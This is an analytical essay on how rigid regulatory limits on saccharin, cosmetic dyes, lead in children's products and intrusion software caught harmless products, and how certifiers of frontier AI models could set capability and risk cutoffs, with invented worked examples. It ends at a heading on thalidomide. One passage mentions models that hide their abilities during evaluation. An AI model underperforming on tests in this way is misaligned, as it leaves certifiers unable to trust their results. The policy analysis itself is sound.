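In March 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed banning the sweetener saccharin, after a Canadian study found bladder cancer in rats that ate large amounts of it. FDA officials pointed out that the law required the ban, according to American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine*. Canada announced a ban the same day, but Canadians could still buy cyclamate, a sweetener the United States had banned in 1969. Americans had no other calorie-free sweetener, and diabetics and dieters protested loudly.

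In April the FDA offered to allow saccharin as tablets or powder, but not in prepared foods and drinks. Congress wanted more. In November President Carter signed a law that postponed the ban for 18 months and required a cancer warning on products containing saccharin, according to an Associated Press story reprinted in Reason's *Saccharin Saga*. Congress then kept renewing the postponement.

The National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, did not take saccharin off its list of carcinogens until 2000. The Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin's mostly sweet following* (2010) explains that the rats had eaten diets of at least 3% saccharin, far more than any person would, and that their tumours came from a bladder irritation that depends on the composition of rat urine. On 21 December 2000 President Clinton signed the law removing the warning label, according to Food Engineering's *Congress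 Clears Saccharin*.

In 1977, Congress kept saccharin on the market because it judged that the benefit to millions of users outweighed an uncertain risk. Saccharin turned out to be harmless, but it carried a misleading label for 23 years.

### A risk of one in 19 billion

In the mid-1980s the FDA tried to create an exception of its own. Its commissioner claimed discretion to approve dyes that cause cancer in animals if the risk to people was insignificant, and Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, listed ten dyes that might qualify. In August 1986 the agency approved two of them, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for externally applied cosmetics.

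Both dyes had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists estimated that a user's lifetime risk of cancer was at most one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans then alive had run those risks, the orange dye would most likely have caused no cancers, and the red one about 27 over their lifetimes. The FDA proposed to treat any lifetime risk below one in a million as trivial. Eating one peanut every 250 days with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural mould poison, would carry that much risk.

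Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued and won. The D.C. Circuit accepted the risk figures for the sake of argument and agreed that the risks were trivial. But it held, "with some reluctance", that the clause required a ban once the FDA found that a dye caused cancer in animals, however small the risk to people. The FDA had also argued that a dye with so small a human risk didn't "induce cancer" in the legal sense. The judges rejected this as a way of undoing the rule by redefining its words.

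The court also saw that the rule could make people less safe. The law let the FDA tolerate small risks from toxic dyes that did not cause cancer. A manufacturer might therefore replace a carcinogenic dye that posed a one-in-20-million risk with a toxic one that posed a one-in-10-million risk. As far as the court could tell, nobody had mentioned this to Congress when it passed the clause. But Congress had been alarmed about cancer, thought the public could do without a few colours, and expected the FDA to come back if the rule worked badly. The court suggested that the time to do so "may well have arrived".

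Three years earlier, in *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984), the Sixth Circuit had let the FDA approve Green No. 5, a dye containing traces of a carcinogenic impurity. The dye as a whole hadn't caused cancer in tests, so the clause didn't apply. The two decisions are consistent readings of the statute, but they make an odd safety policy. A dye's approval depended on whether the laboratory had fed the rats the dye or the impurity, and the FDA could consider the size of the risk to people only if it was the impurity.

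### Relief for pesticides but not for Red No. 3

In 1992 a third appeals court applied the same reasoning to pesticide residues in processed food, which then counted as food additives. The Environmental Protection Agency could no longer allow a carcinogenic residue just because its risk was tiny. Farmers and food companies had much more at stake than lipstick makers. In 1996 Congress voted without opposition in either chamber to take pesticide residues out of the clause and require "a reasonable certainty of no harm" instead. The law also told the agency to add a safety margin for children, which helped win over environmental groups.

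Food colours stayed under the old rule. In January 2025, the FDA's order *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025) withdrew approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets, cakes and frozen desserts. The dye causes thyroid tumours in male rats through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats. Researchers found no such effect in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. The FDA estimated people's highest exposure at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while the dose with no observed thyroid effect in male rats was 35.8 milligrams per kilogram. The FDA put the margin at 210-fold, though dividing the two figures gives about 143. It concluded that the dye met the ordinary safety standard but that it had to revoke the approval anyway, "as a matter of law".

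Some supporters of the ban on Red No. 3 think it came far too late. The research linking the dye to cancer is well established, as Shaheen writes in a law-review article, but only for male rats. The FDA and regulators in Europe and Australia all judge the rat tumours to be of limited relevance to humans.

The FDA had stopped allowing Red No. 3 in cosmetics in 1990 because of the same rat tumours. The dye stayed legal in food for another 35 years, until consumer groups filed a petition that forced a decision, so even a rule that leaves no discretion depends on somebody to invoke it. Food companies have until 15 January 2027 to change their recipes and drug companies until 18 January 2028. Venable's *Red Dye No. 3 Ban at FDA and What's Next* (2025), a law firm's note, adds that other countries still allow some uses. The loss to shoppers is small because other red colours exist, but by the FDA's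 own account the ban brings them almost no benefit.

### Lead in children's motorcycles, bicycles and books

Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in August 2008, a year after companies recalled millions of toys, many of them for lead paint. The Act limits the lead in any accessible part of a product meant mainly for children aged 12 or younger. The limit was 600 parts per million (ppm) from February 2009 and 300 ppm from August 2009. It was to fall to 100 ppm in August 2011, unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) found this technically infeasible for a particular product.

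Children's all-terrain vehicles and motorcycles contained far more lead than the limit allowed. Their makers asked the CPSC to exempt steel with up to 3,500 ppm of lead, aluminium with up to 4,000 and copper alloys with up to 40,000, according to the Federal Register's *Notice of Stay of Enforcement Pertaining to Youth Motorized Recreational Vehicles* (2009). They submitted a study estimating that riders would take in far less lead from the vehicles than from food and water, with no measurable effect on their blood.

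The CPSC refused to grant an exemption, which the Act allowed only if use of the product wouldn't lead to "the absorption of any lead into the human body". The makers' own study found that a child who touched the brake levers would swallow a little lead, and some of that would reach the bloodstream. In a January 2010 CPSC statement, Commissioner Robert Adler called the conditions for an exemption "almost impossible-to-meet".

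Some manufacturers told dealers to take children's vehicles out of their showrooms, and some dealers refused to service those they had already sold. One company relabelled its models for ages six and ten as suitable only for ages 12 and over, which took them outside the Act, and told dealers that they could remove the speed limiters. Most children who die while driving ATVs are on adult-sized machines, so the CPSC feared that parents would put their children on these machines, which are much more dangerous to them than lead in a brake lever. Nancy Nord, the acting chair, wrote in an April 2009 CPSC statement that she was denying the exemption because the law's clear language required her to, though the result might endanger children.

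In May 2009 the CPSC promised not to enforce the limits on these vehicles for two years if the makers measured the lead in each part and filed plans to reduce it. Racer X's *Federal Safety Agency Grants Reprieve to Kids' Dirtbikes & All-terrain Vehicles* (2011) reports that the agency later extended the pause in enforcement to the end of 2011. The pause didn't make the vehicles legal, and the industry complained in the trade magazine F&I and Showroom that it was still vulnerable to lawsuits and to action by other federal and state agencies.

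In June 2009, the CPSC again denied an exemption and suspended enforcement, this time for bicycles, whose valve stems, spoke nipples and brake levers exceeded the lead limit. The Federal Register's *Notice of Stay of Enforcement Pertaining to Bicycles and Related Products* (2009) raises the concern that a brake lever made from lead-free metal might be more likely to break. Nord told Bicycle Retailer (2009) that CPSC staff wouldn't have recommended regulating the exposure. Mondaq's *CPSC Proposes Changes to Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act Citing Enforceability Problems* lists ballpoint pens and brass band instruments among the other products the Act could ban.

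Old children's books were a harder case. Some printers used inks containing lead before 1985, and because the Act applied to goods already on shelves, charity shops and libraries didn't know what they could lawfully sell or lend. Many thrift shops and a couple of libraries reportedly removed books, according to Rare Book Hub's *Old Children's Books Still at Risk from Lead Content Rules*. Commissioner Thomas Moore refused to give books a blanket exemption, saying the CPSC couldn't rely on the claim that everyone knew children's books were free of lead, since some had turned out to contain it. But lead in ink matters only if it gets into a child's body, and children old enough to read rarely chew books.

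The case for the Act starts with the fact that lead damages children's brains and has no known safe level. A limit on content is also easy to enforce. Inspectors at ports can measure a toy's lead content with an X-ray device, but they cannot measure how much lead a child will absorb over years of play. In fiscal year 2009 the CPSC identified 338 violations of the lead-content limits, most often by this kind of screening, according to Abnormal Use's *New CPSC Recommendations for Lead Content/Lead Paint Limits* (2010). The count does not include an estimate of how many of the products would have hurt anyone.

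The CPSC asked Congress for more flexibility in January 2010, and Congress passed *Public Law 112-28* (2011) 19 months later. The law exempts off-highway vehicles from the lead limits and sets a limit of 300 ppm for the metal parts of bicycles from 2012. It also exempts most used children's products, but not metal jewellery. This exemption covers lending as well as selling, which protects libraries. New books must still meet the lead limit, but publishers of ordinary books no longer have to pay for independent tests.

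The law also replaced the test for exemptions. A maker must now show that the product can't practicably do without the lead, that children are unlikely to mouth or swallow the part, and that an exemption would cause no measurable increase in a child's blood lead. The ATV makers' study had claimed in 2009 that there would be no measurable increase, but under the old test that wasn't grounds for an exemption.

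### The export control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2013) that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Its decisions aren't binding. Each member writes the agreed list into its own export law, and changes to the list need every member's consent.

In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", after journalists and researchers found European spyware on the devices of dissidents in countries such as Bahrain and Ethiopia. The definition covers software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. The software must also extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that it runs somebody else's instructions. The controls covered the systems for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with such software, and the technical knowledge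 for developing it. They excluded the intrusion software itself, so that people wouldn't break the law by carrying an infected phone across a border.

But security researchers need the same knowledge. To convince a software company that a flaw is serious, a researcher often has to explain how an attacker could get past the program's defences and run code. Such an explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Companies that test their customers' networks also use tools that deliver simulated attacks.

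In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the control into effect. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, and the department would normally refuse one for products that supported zero-day attacks. Sharing controlled knowledge with a foreign colleague in the same American office would count as an export. Google said it might have to apply for thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Published information was exempt, so a researcher could publish a flaw without a licence but might need one to warn a foreign manufacturer privately. Good practice is to warn the manufacturer privately first, so that it has time to fix the flaw before criminals learn of it.

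The department had said that it didn't intend to restrict research on flaws. Researchers doubted that this assurance would protect them, and the department received well over 200 comments, most of them critical. By the end of July it had promised to rewrite the rule. Japan had adopted the control, however, and that autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. Such contests pay people to find flaws, which the manufacturers then fix.

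Human rights groups had good reason to want some control, because spyware companies tend to say that they sell only to lawful police forces, and a customs officer can't check how the buyer will use the product. A definition based on what the software does avoids relying on the seller's word. The control also had some effect on the companies it was meant for. Italy revoked the general export licence of the spyware maker Hacking Team in 2016, after leaked documents exposed its customers. European members had applied the control since the end of 2014 with fewer public complaints, so the severe licensing terms in the American draft were probably a large part of the problem.

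The United States decided in early 2016 to renegotiate the text. The other members didn't agree on the main changes at that December's meeting, but they did a year later. The 2017 version exempts knowledge that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. It also uses "command and control", a narrower term for directing software on someone else's machine, in place of the vague wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software.

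The Commerce Department published its new rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. It lets exporters send the controlled items to most countries without a licence. They still need one for many government customers in countries of concern, and whenever they have reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer without the computer owner's authorisation. Intrusion software is still defined by its technical function, but whether an exporter needs a licence now depends mostly on the recipient and the purpose.

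For more than eight years after the original agreement, American companies needed no licence under this control. That spared both the researchers and any American seller of spyware.

### Who could correct the mistake, and how quickly

The times below run from the point at which each rule, proposal or ruling threatened the harmless product.

| What the rule caught | Temporary relief | Lasting relief | Who gave lasting relief |
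|---|---|---|---|
| Saccharin | 8 months | 23 years, when the warning label went | Congress |
| Two cosmetic dyes | None | None | Nobody; the court held that only Congress could |
| Pesticide residues in processed food | None | 4 years | Congress |
| Children's ATVs | 3 months | 2½ years | Congress |
| Reports of software flaws | Just over 2 months, when the US promised to rewrite its draft | 4 years for the shared text; 8 for the US rule | All Wassenaar members, then the Commerce Department |

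The CPSC and the Commerce Department acted within months because the CPSC could suspend enforcement and the Commerce Department could abandon its draft, but neither could change the text it was implementing. The courts did not help the makers of harmless products, because a judge who finds a statute clear must apply it even when the result is silly.

Congress could change these limits, but it did so when many people were angry. Sweetener users, farmers and motorcycle riders eventually got the changes they wanted. The makers of two obscure dyes did not, although the danger from one of them, Orange No. 17, was extremely small. A developer of a niche AI model would be in the dye makers' position, because few people would complain if the model were blocked.

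### The case for bright lines, and its limits

These regimes are a biased sample, because people remember a rule for its absurd results. Judging them fairly would also require counting the children whom the lead limits protected and the carcinogens that companies never tried to put in food because they knew the FDA would have to refuse, but those numbers don't exist.

A fixed limit is easy to apply. A port inspector can check a product with an X-ray device, without a toxicologist, and a toy company can test its own product before shipping it. A rule based on risk needs a study for each product, and the studies are often poor. Makers of all-terrain vehicles, for example, gave the US Consumer Product Safety Commission no measurements of the lead in most of their parts and extrapolated from tests of jewellery and a tap instead.

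Risk estimates are also easier to dispute than lead readings. Both sides in the dye case accepted that the scientists had filled gaps in the evidence with assumptions, and the court noted that choosing those assumptions is partly a matter of policy. If the FDA had won, every company with a carcinogenic additive would have had a reason to commission its own estimate. An agency with little money and no power to disregard those estimates may well lose many of the disputes to companies that know their products better.

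Bright lines give only partial protection against lobbying. An agency under pressure can point to the statute, as the FDA did over saccharin, but the pressure then moves to the legislature, which tends to favor popular products.

The harm from a false positive depends on what people lose. Congress accepted a rigid rule for dyes because it thought that colours had "no value at all", in Representative Delaney's words, apart from looking nice. That reasoning doesn't apply to a child's ATV when the alternative is an adult one, or to a warning about a software flaw. It wouldn't apply to most frontier AI models either, because wrongly blocking one would deprive people of medical, scientific and defensive uses as well as trivial ones.

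AI thresholds also differ in how much they gain from being bright lines. Like the lead limit, a limit on training compute can be checked by anyone with the records, but it indicates little about harm. A capability threshold based on whether a model can find unknown flaws in "many hardened" systems ignores the user's purpose, as the intrusion-software definition did. But certifiers can't measure that ability with an instrument, so they need expensive tests and contested judgements, which a bright line is supposed to avoid.

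## Setting the cutoff: the cost of each kind of error

With any given capability test, a certifier who lowers the cutoff to catch more dangerous models also flags more harmless ones.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with breast X-rays. A radiologist who acts whenever the chance of cancer reaches 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and give false alarms to 20 of every 100 healthy women. If she acts at 2% instead, she might find 95 of every 100 cancers but give false alarms to 50 of every 100 healthy women. If 1 woman in 100 has cancer, the lower cutoff adds 198 false alarms for each extra cancer found, because healthy women greatly outnumber sick ones.

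Where to set the cutoff depends on how bad each kind of error is. The theory for such choices grew out of work on signal detection during and after the Second World War, as *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recounts. Medical researchers now use it to set cutoffs for tests. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C*, for example, uses it to choose the liver stiffness at which to treat a patient.

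### The expected-cost rule

The calculation uses five quantities:

- p is the base rate, the share of tested models that are dangerous.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of dangerous models that the certifier flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless models that the certifier flags.
- C_FN is the cost of a false negative, meaning the extra harm from passing a dangerous model instead of flagging it.
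- C_FP is the cost of a false positive, meaning the loss from flagging a harmless model instead of passing it.

Out of all the models tested, the certifier wrongly passes a fraction p(1 − TPR) and wrongly flags a fraction (1 − p)FPR. Multiplying each fraction by its cost and adding the results gives the expected cost per model:

p(1 − TPR) × C_FN + (1 − p)FPR × C_FP

To find the cutoff that makes this as small as possible, consider only the models that get one particular score. Passing them all costs p × C_FN × (how common the score is among dangerous models). Flagging them all costs (1 − p) × C_FP × (how common it is among harmless models). The certifier should flag them if passing costs more. Dividing one expression by the other gives the rule:

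flag when the likelihood ratio is greater than ((1 − p)/p) × (C_FP/C_FN)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the score is among dangerous models than among harmless ones. The certifier flags a model when this ratio exceeds a cutoff, which should be higher if dangerous models are rare and lower if missing one would be very harmful. According to a result in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, no other way of using the same scores has a lower expected loss, whatever the losses from the two kinds of error.

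The rule is equivalent to flagging a model when the probability that it is dangerous, given its score, exceeds C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN). If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false positive, this threshold is 5%, the same as the radiologist's stricter standard. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%.

### A hundred invented models

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certifier tests 100 models, 5 of them dangerous. The harmless models' scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 0, and the dangerous models' scores follow one centred on 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of each group's scores lie within 1 point of its centre. Because the curves overlap, some harmless models will outscore some dangerous ones.

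| Cutoff | Harmless models flagged, of 95 | Dangerous models caught, of 5 | Cost ratio (C_FN to C_FP) that makes this cutoff best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 4.9 | 140 to 1 |
| 1 | 15 | 4.2 | 19 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.6 to 1 |

Fractions of a model appear because the counts are averages over many such batches. At a score of x, the likelihood ratio for these two curves is e^(2x − 2), which equals 1 at x = 1, halfway between the centres. With a base rate of 5%, (1 − p)/p is 19. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false positive, the right-hand side of the rule is 19 × 1/19 = 1, so the best cutoff is a score of 1. If each false positive counts as 1 and each miss as 19, the total for the 100 models is about 30 at that cutoff and about 50 at a cutoff of either 0 or 2.

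If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, the right-hand side falls to 0.019 and the best cutoff falls to about −1. The certifier then catches practically every dangerous model but flags about 84% of the harmless ones, or 80 of the 95. The total cost is about 87 units, only slightly less than the 95 units it would cost to flag all 100 models without testing them.

A certifier who sets the cutoff with a standard formula may be accepting a cost ratio without choosing it. Youden's index, which is popular in medicine, picks the cutoff where TPR exceeds FPR by the most. Its inventor said that it treats the two errors as equally undesirable, but *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this is true only when half of all cases are positive. In the invented example, the index picks a cutoff of 1, which is best only if one missed dangerous model is as bad as 19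 flagged harmless ones. A certifier who thought the two errors were equally bad should choose a cutoff of about 2.5, and would miss two-thirds of the dangerous models.

### The value of a better test

The overlap between the two curves causes all these errors, and moving the cutoff doesn't change the overlap. Suppose a better test puts the centres 4 points apart instead of 2. The table gives the share of harmless models flagged at the best cutoff for each test.

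| How much worse a miss is than a false positive | Centres 2 apart | Centres 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 19 times | 16% | 2% |
| 100 times | 43% | 6% |
| 1,000 times | 84% | 16% |
| 10,000 times | 98% | 33% |

At a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1, the better test cuts the share of harmless models flagged from 84% to 16% and still misses about one dangerous model in 700. The total cost falls from 87 units to 22. With the weaker test, a certifier would have to raise the cutoff to 1 to reach 16%, and would then miss about one dangerous model in six. A certifier with money to reduce false positives should therefore usually spend it on improving the test.

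Disagreements about how bad each kind of error is also matter less with a better test. With the weaker test, an official who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive would flag 41 percentage points more of the harmless models than one who thinks it is 100 times as bad. With the better test, the difference would be 10 points.

Testers can reduce some known sources of error, even though nobody can measure how far apart the centres are for a real capability test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using enough scenarios to cover the main threats, enough participants in human trials, and methods for catching models that hide their abilities. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, would have been a better test with more participants.

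The other way to reduce the damage is to make each false positive less harmful. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as holding back a harmless model, and the certifier finds a safeguard that protects just as well but places a tenth of the burden on a harmless model's developer and users. The cost ratio rises to 1,000 to 1, so with the weaker test the certifier should flag about 80 harmless models instead of 41, but the total cost falls from 58 units to 9. A regime with many false positives can therefore be better than one with few, if the response to a flag is mild. Swets and colleagues add that a decision-maker with several possible responses can set two or three cutoffs. A certifier might require monitoring above a low score and hold a model back only above a much higher one.

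### Several tests at once

Certifiers rarely rely on one test. Suppose they run four, each of which flags 5% of harmless models, and treat a model as dangerous if it fails any of them. If the tests err independently, a harmless model passes all four with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the certifiers wrongly flag about 19% of harmless models. If the tests tend to make mistakes on the same models, the figure will be between 5% and 19%.

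If all four tests measure the same ability, averaging the scores works much better than flagging a model for failing any one test. The average of four independent scores has half the spread of a single score, so if the centres for harmless and dangerous models are 2 standard deviations apart on each test, they are 4 apart on the average. In the invented example, flagging on any one failure would catch about 98% of dangerous models and flag 19% of harmless ones, while averaging could catch the same 98% and flag only 3% of harmless ones.

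Averaging would be a mistake if the tests covered different dangers, such as biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model that could design a pathogen but was useless at everything else would have a low average, which would hide the danger. The certifier would instead have to flag any model that failed even one test, and could keep the overall false positive rate at 5% only by lowering each test's rate to about 1.3%. At that rate, a test like the one in the example would catch 41% of the models that are dangerous in its area, down from 64%.

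Developers' safety frameworks mostly judge each danger separately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds it unclear how to combine those judgements, and whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. American regulators of rocket launches faced a similar question. Until 2016, they set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total stayed about the same, but a launch company could now have a little more of one risk if it had less of another.

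Safety margins can also add up within a single test. Developers already build a buffer into their tests, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes as an amount of training compute or a number of months. The EU's code of practice calls for a safety margin that covers later improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around. Each is a sensible reason for a margin, but suppose three people each lower the cutoff in the invented example by half a point, each for a different reason. The cutoff falls from 1 to −0.5, the share of harmless models flagged rises from 16% to 69%, and the certifier acts as if a miss were about 380 times as bad as a false positive, which none of the three may believe. It would be better to decide once how much worse a miss is than a false positive, and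 to use margins only for errors in measurement.

### Unknown base rates and unlimited costs

A radiologist can look up how common breast cancer is among her patients. A certifier has no such figure for frontier models. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who apply the same theory to standards of proof in science, conclude that nobody can place a threshold without information about base rates. In the invented example with the weaker test, and with a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, the best cutoff flags 84% of harmless models if 5% of models are dangerous. It flags 56% if 1% are dangerous, and 16% if 0.1% are. An honest expert might consider all three base rates plausible. (The share of dangerous cases is probably far lower among individual user requests than among models.)

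A certifier who considers the calculation useless for catastrophic risks still has to put the cutoff somewhere, and Smits points out that any cutoff is the best one for some ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false positive. If a certifier passes a model only when 95% sure that it is harmless, it acts as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false positive. Requiring 99.9% certainty implies a ratio of 999 to 1. Outsiders who know the cutoff and the error rates can work out the implied ratio and ask whether the certifier agrees with it.

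The certifier doesn't need to know the base rate and the cost ratio separately. A base rate of 5% with a cost ratio of 19 to 1 gives the same cutoff as a base rate of 0.1% with a ratio of 999 to 1. A rough idea of which error is worse doesn't settle much here, although Smits argues that it is enough, and that may be true of many medical tests. A miss is clearly worse at both 19 to 1 and 1,000 to 1, but using the higher ratio flags five times as many harmless models. Drug regulators mostly avoid this calculation by fixing acceptable error rates in advance.

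A more serious problem is that some costs have no agreed upper limit. A dangerous model might contribute to thousands of deaths or, some researchers fear, to human extinction. As C_FN grows, the best cutoff falls until the certifier flags every model, and the test no longer affects the decision. Avoiding that result requires some limit on C_FN. Treating it as infinite doesn't help, because wrongly holding back a model could also contribute to a catastrophe, for instance if the model would have found a flaw in a power grid's software before an attacker did. If both costs are infinite, the formula can't be used to set a cutoff.

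*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that being very cautious matters more than having perfectly calibrated estimates of catastrophe. Many people accept probabilities of human extinction far above the limits that regulators set for the death of a single person. The essay argues that people should tolerate a much lower risk of extinction from AI than of a skyscraper collapsing, because humanity gets no second chance after extinction and no other threat is so urgent that superintelligent AI is the only hope of surviving it.

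The point about second chances is a good reason to make C_FN very large for errors that nobody can undo, but it applies less to most of the harms that current thresholds cover. A billion-dollar cyberattack is terrible, but people recover from it. A very low risk limit is useful only if somebody can show that a model meets it, as structural engineers can for a skyscraper. If nobody can estimate the risk from a model to within a factor of a thousand, a limit of one in a billion would stop harmless models and dangerous ones alike. A supporter of precaution might accept that, but should then argue for a pause on releases, since certification would add nothing.

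Reversibility also gives the certifier a reason to treat forms of release differently. Missing a dangerous model is worse if nobody can recall its weights, so the certifier could reasonably set a lower cutoff for the same model if its developer plans to publish the weights.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions with this much uncertainty. It describes an alternative, robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many plausible futures and look for an option that does acceptably in most of them, rather than the best option for a single forecast. In the invented example, a certifier might be unable to choose between ratios of 19 to 1 and 1,000 to 1.

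| Cutoff | Total cost if a miss is 19 times as bad | Total cost if a miss is 1,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 80 | 87 |
| 0 | 50 | 161 |
| 1 | 30 | 808 |

A cutoff of 1 is best in one future and disastrous in the other, while a cutoff of −1 is never more than 50 units worse than the best cutoff in either future. This is a reasonable argument for caution, and it doesn't assume that any error causes infinite loss. But the result depends on which futures the certifier includes. The two kinds of error might be equally bad, and in that case a cutoff of −1 would lose 80 units when a different cutoff would lose only 4. Robust methods remain largely untested for frontier AI.

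### Acceptable risk in older industries

The expected-cost rule weighs the two kinds of error against each other, but regulators of nuclear power and aviation more often set a limit on the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several of these limits.

| Activity | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
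| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 10, 100 or 1,000 people | 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 million or 1 in a billion per year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
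| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The aviation limit amounts to one catastrophic failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). When a risk falls between the two British nuclear limits, operators must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics say this standard is vague and leads to harmful risk aversion.

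The Dutch rule requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be 100 times less likely. This gives extra weight to large disasters without treating any of them as infinitely bad. A regulator could write a similar rule for AI, but extending it from a thousand deaths to a billion would require probabilities too low for anyone to check.

Borrowing an acceptable risk figure from another industry leaves a lot of room for choice. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable British figure for transport is 100,000 times higher than the acceptable Swiss one for tunnels and fixed installations. Regulators agree much more closely on the acceptable risk to one person, which many set at 1 in a million per year. Koessler and colleagues suspect this is partly because regulators copied one another.

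### Numerical risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues propose similar limits for AI. A risk threshold might cap how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Because the cap applies directly to the risk of harm, in principle it would not restrict models that have an alarming ability but add little danger. The researchers think companies have looked mainly at whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, not at how likely that is, which can make capability thresholds too strict.

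One proposal is to use a risk threshold to help choose the capability threshold, and then test for the capability. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and from that work out the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high. Companies would not base release decisions on risk estimates alone, because the estimates are still too unreliable.

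Suppose a regulator allows a model to raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by at most 1 in 10,000. If analysts expect one group to attempt an attack every 50 years, the chance of an attempt in any year is about 2%, so the model may raise a group's chance of success by at most half a percentage point. If attempts are ten times rarer, the limit is 5 percentage points. The laboratory trial's estimate of about two extra successes per 100 novices would exceed the first limit but not the second, assuming that results from harmless tasks carry over to real attacks.

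The threshold therefore depends as much on a guess about terrorists as on any test of the model. Neither companies nor governments can do this calculation well alone because, as Koessler and colleagues note, companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers.

A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. With so little data, a company could reach almost any figure and make it look scientific. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate each stage of an attack, so that nobody can steer the total. That would help, though a company that chooses the assessors still has some influence over the result. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the acceptable level of risk, because the people at risk are mostly not the company's customers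 or shareholders.

Later work has focused on the estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a method from Murray and colleagues that splits an attack into a sequence of events and estimates how often each would succeed without AI. It then uses benchmark scores to estimate how much a model would change those rates, and combines the results into an overall risk estimate. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The method makes its assumptions visible, but it still relies on benchmark scores, which are an imperfect proxy for real attacks.

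The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers capability thresholds for now in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) because they are easier to measure, but it acknowledges that they can miss how people will use a model. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments skipped the public debate about how safe is safe enough, and that promoters of AI instead talked of an arms race, which lowered safety standards.

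Companies have begun to quantify the severity of potential harms but not their probability. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 0% for a fully quantified risk tolerance because it assigns no probability to that harm. Anthropic's draft bill also quantifies severity without assigning a probability.

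## What drug approval shows about the two errors

Proposals for certifying AI models copy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more often than any other regulator. The FDA caps the chance of approving a useless drug at much the same level for every disease, rather than calculating a cutoff from estimates of the base rate and cost ratio, as the expected-cost rule requires.

### How a drug gets approved

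A company first tests a new drug on animals, then on people in three phases. Phase I usually gives it to a few dozen healthy volunteers to check for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose. In Phase II, up to a few hundred patients take it. Phase III randomly assigns hundreds or thousands of patients to the drug or to a comparison treatment, often a placebo. The company sends all the results to the FDA, which decides whether it may sell the drug. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this combination of compulsory testing and an official veto "approval regulation". They note that most of its cost comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision.

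The success threshold for a Phase III trial normally gives a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Companies usually make the trial large enough that a drug with the hoped-for effect has a 10% or 20% chance of failing. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials. This cuts a useless drug's chance of passing both to about 0.06%, but a useful drug with a 10% chance of failing each trial has a 19% chance of failing at least one.

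Statisticians call approving a useless drug a false positive (or Type I error), because the trial showed an effect that wasn't there. The names are reversed for a certifier testing for danger, so approving a dangerous product is a false negative and refusing a safe one is a false positive.

A drug that passes its trials can still fail on safety. FDA staff weigh its benefit against its side effects for a specific use, which the label then states. Many cancer drugs have side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill.

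### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

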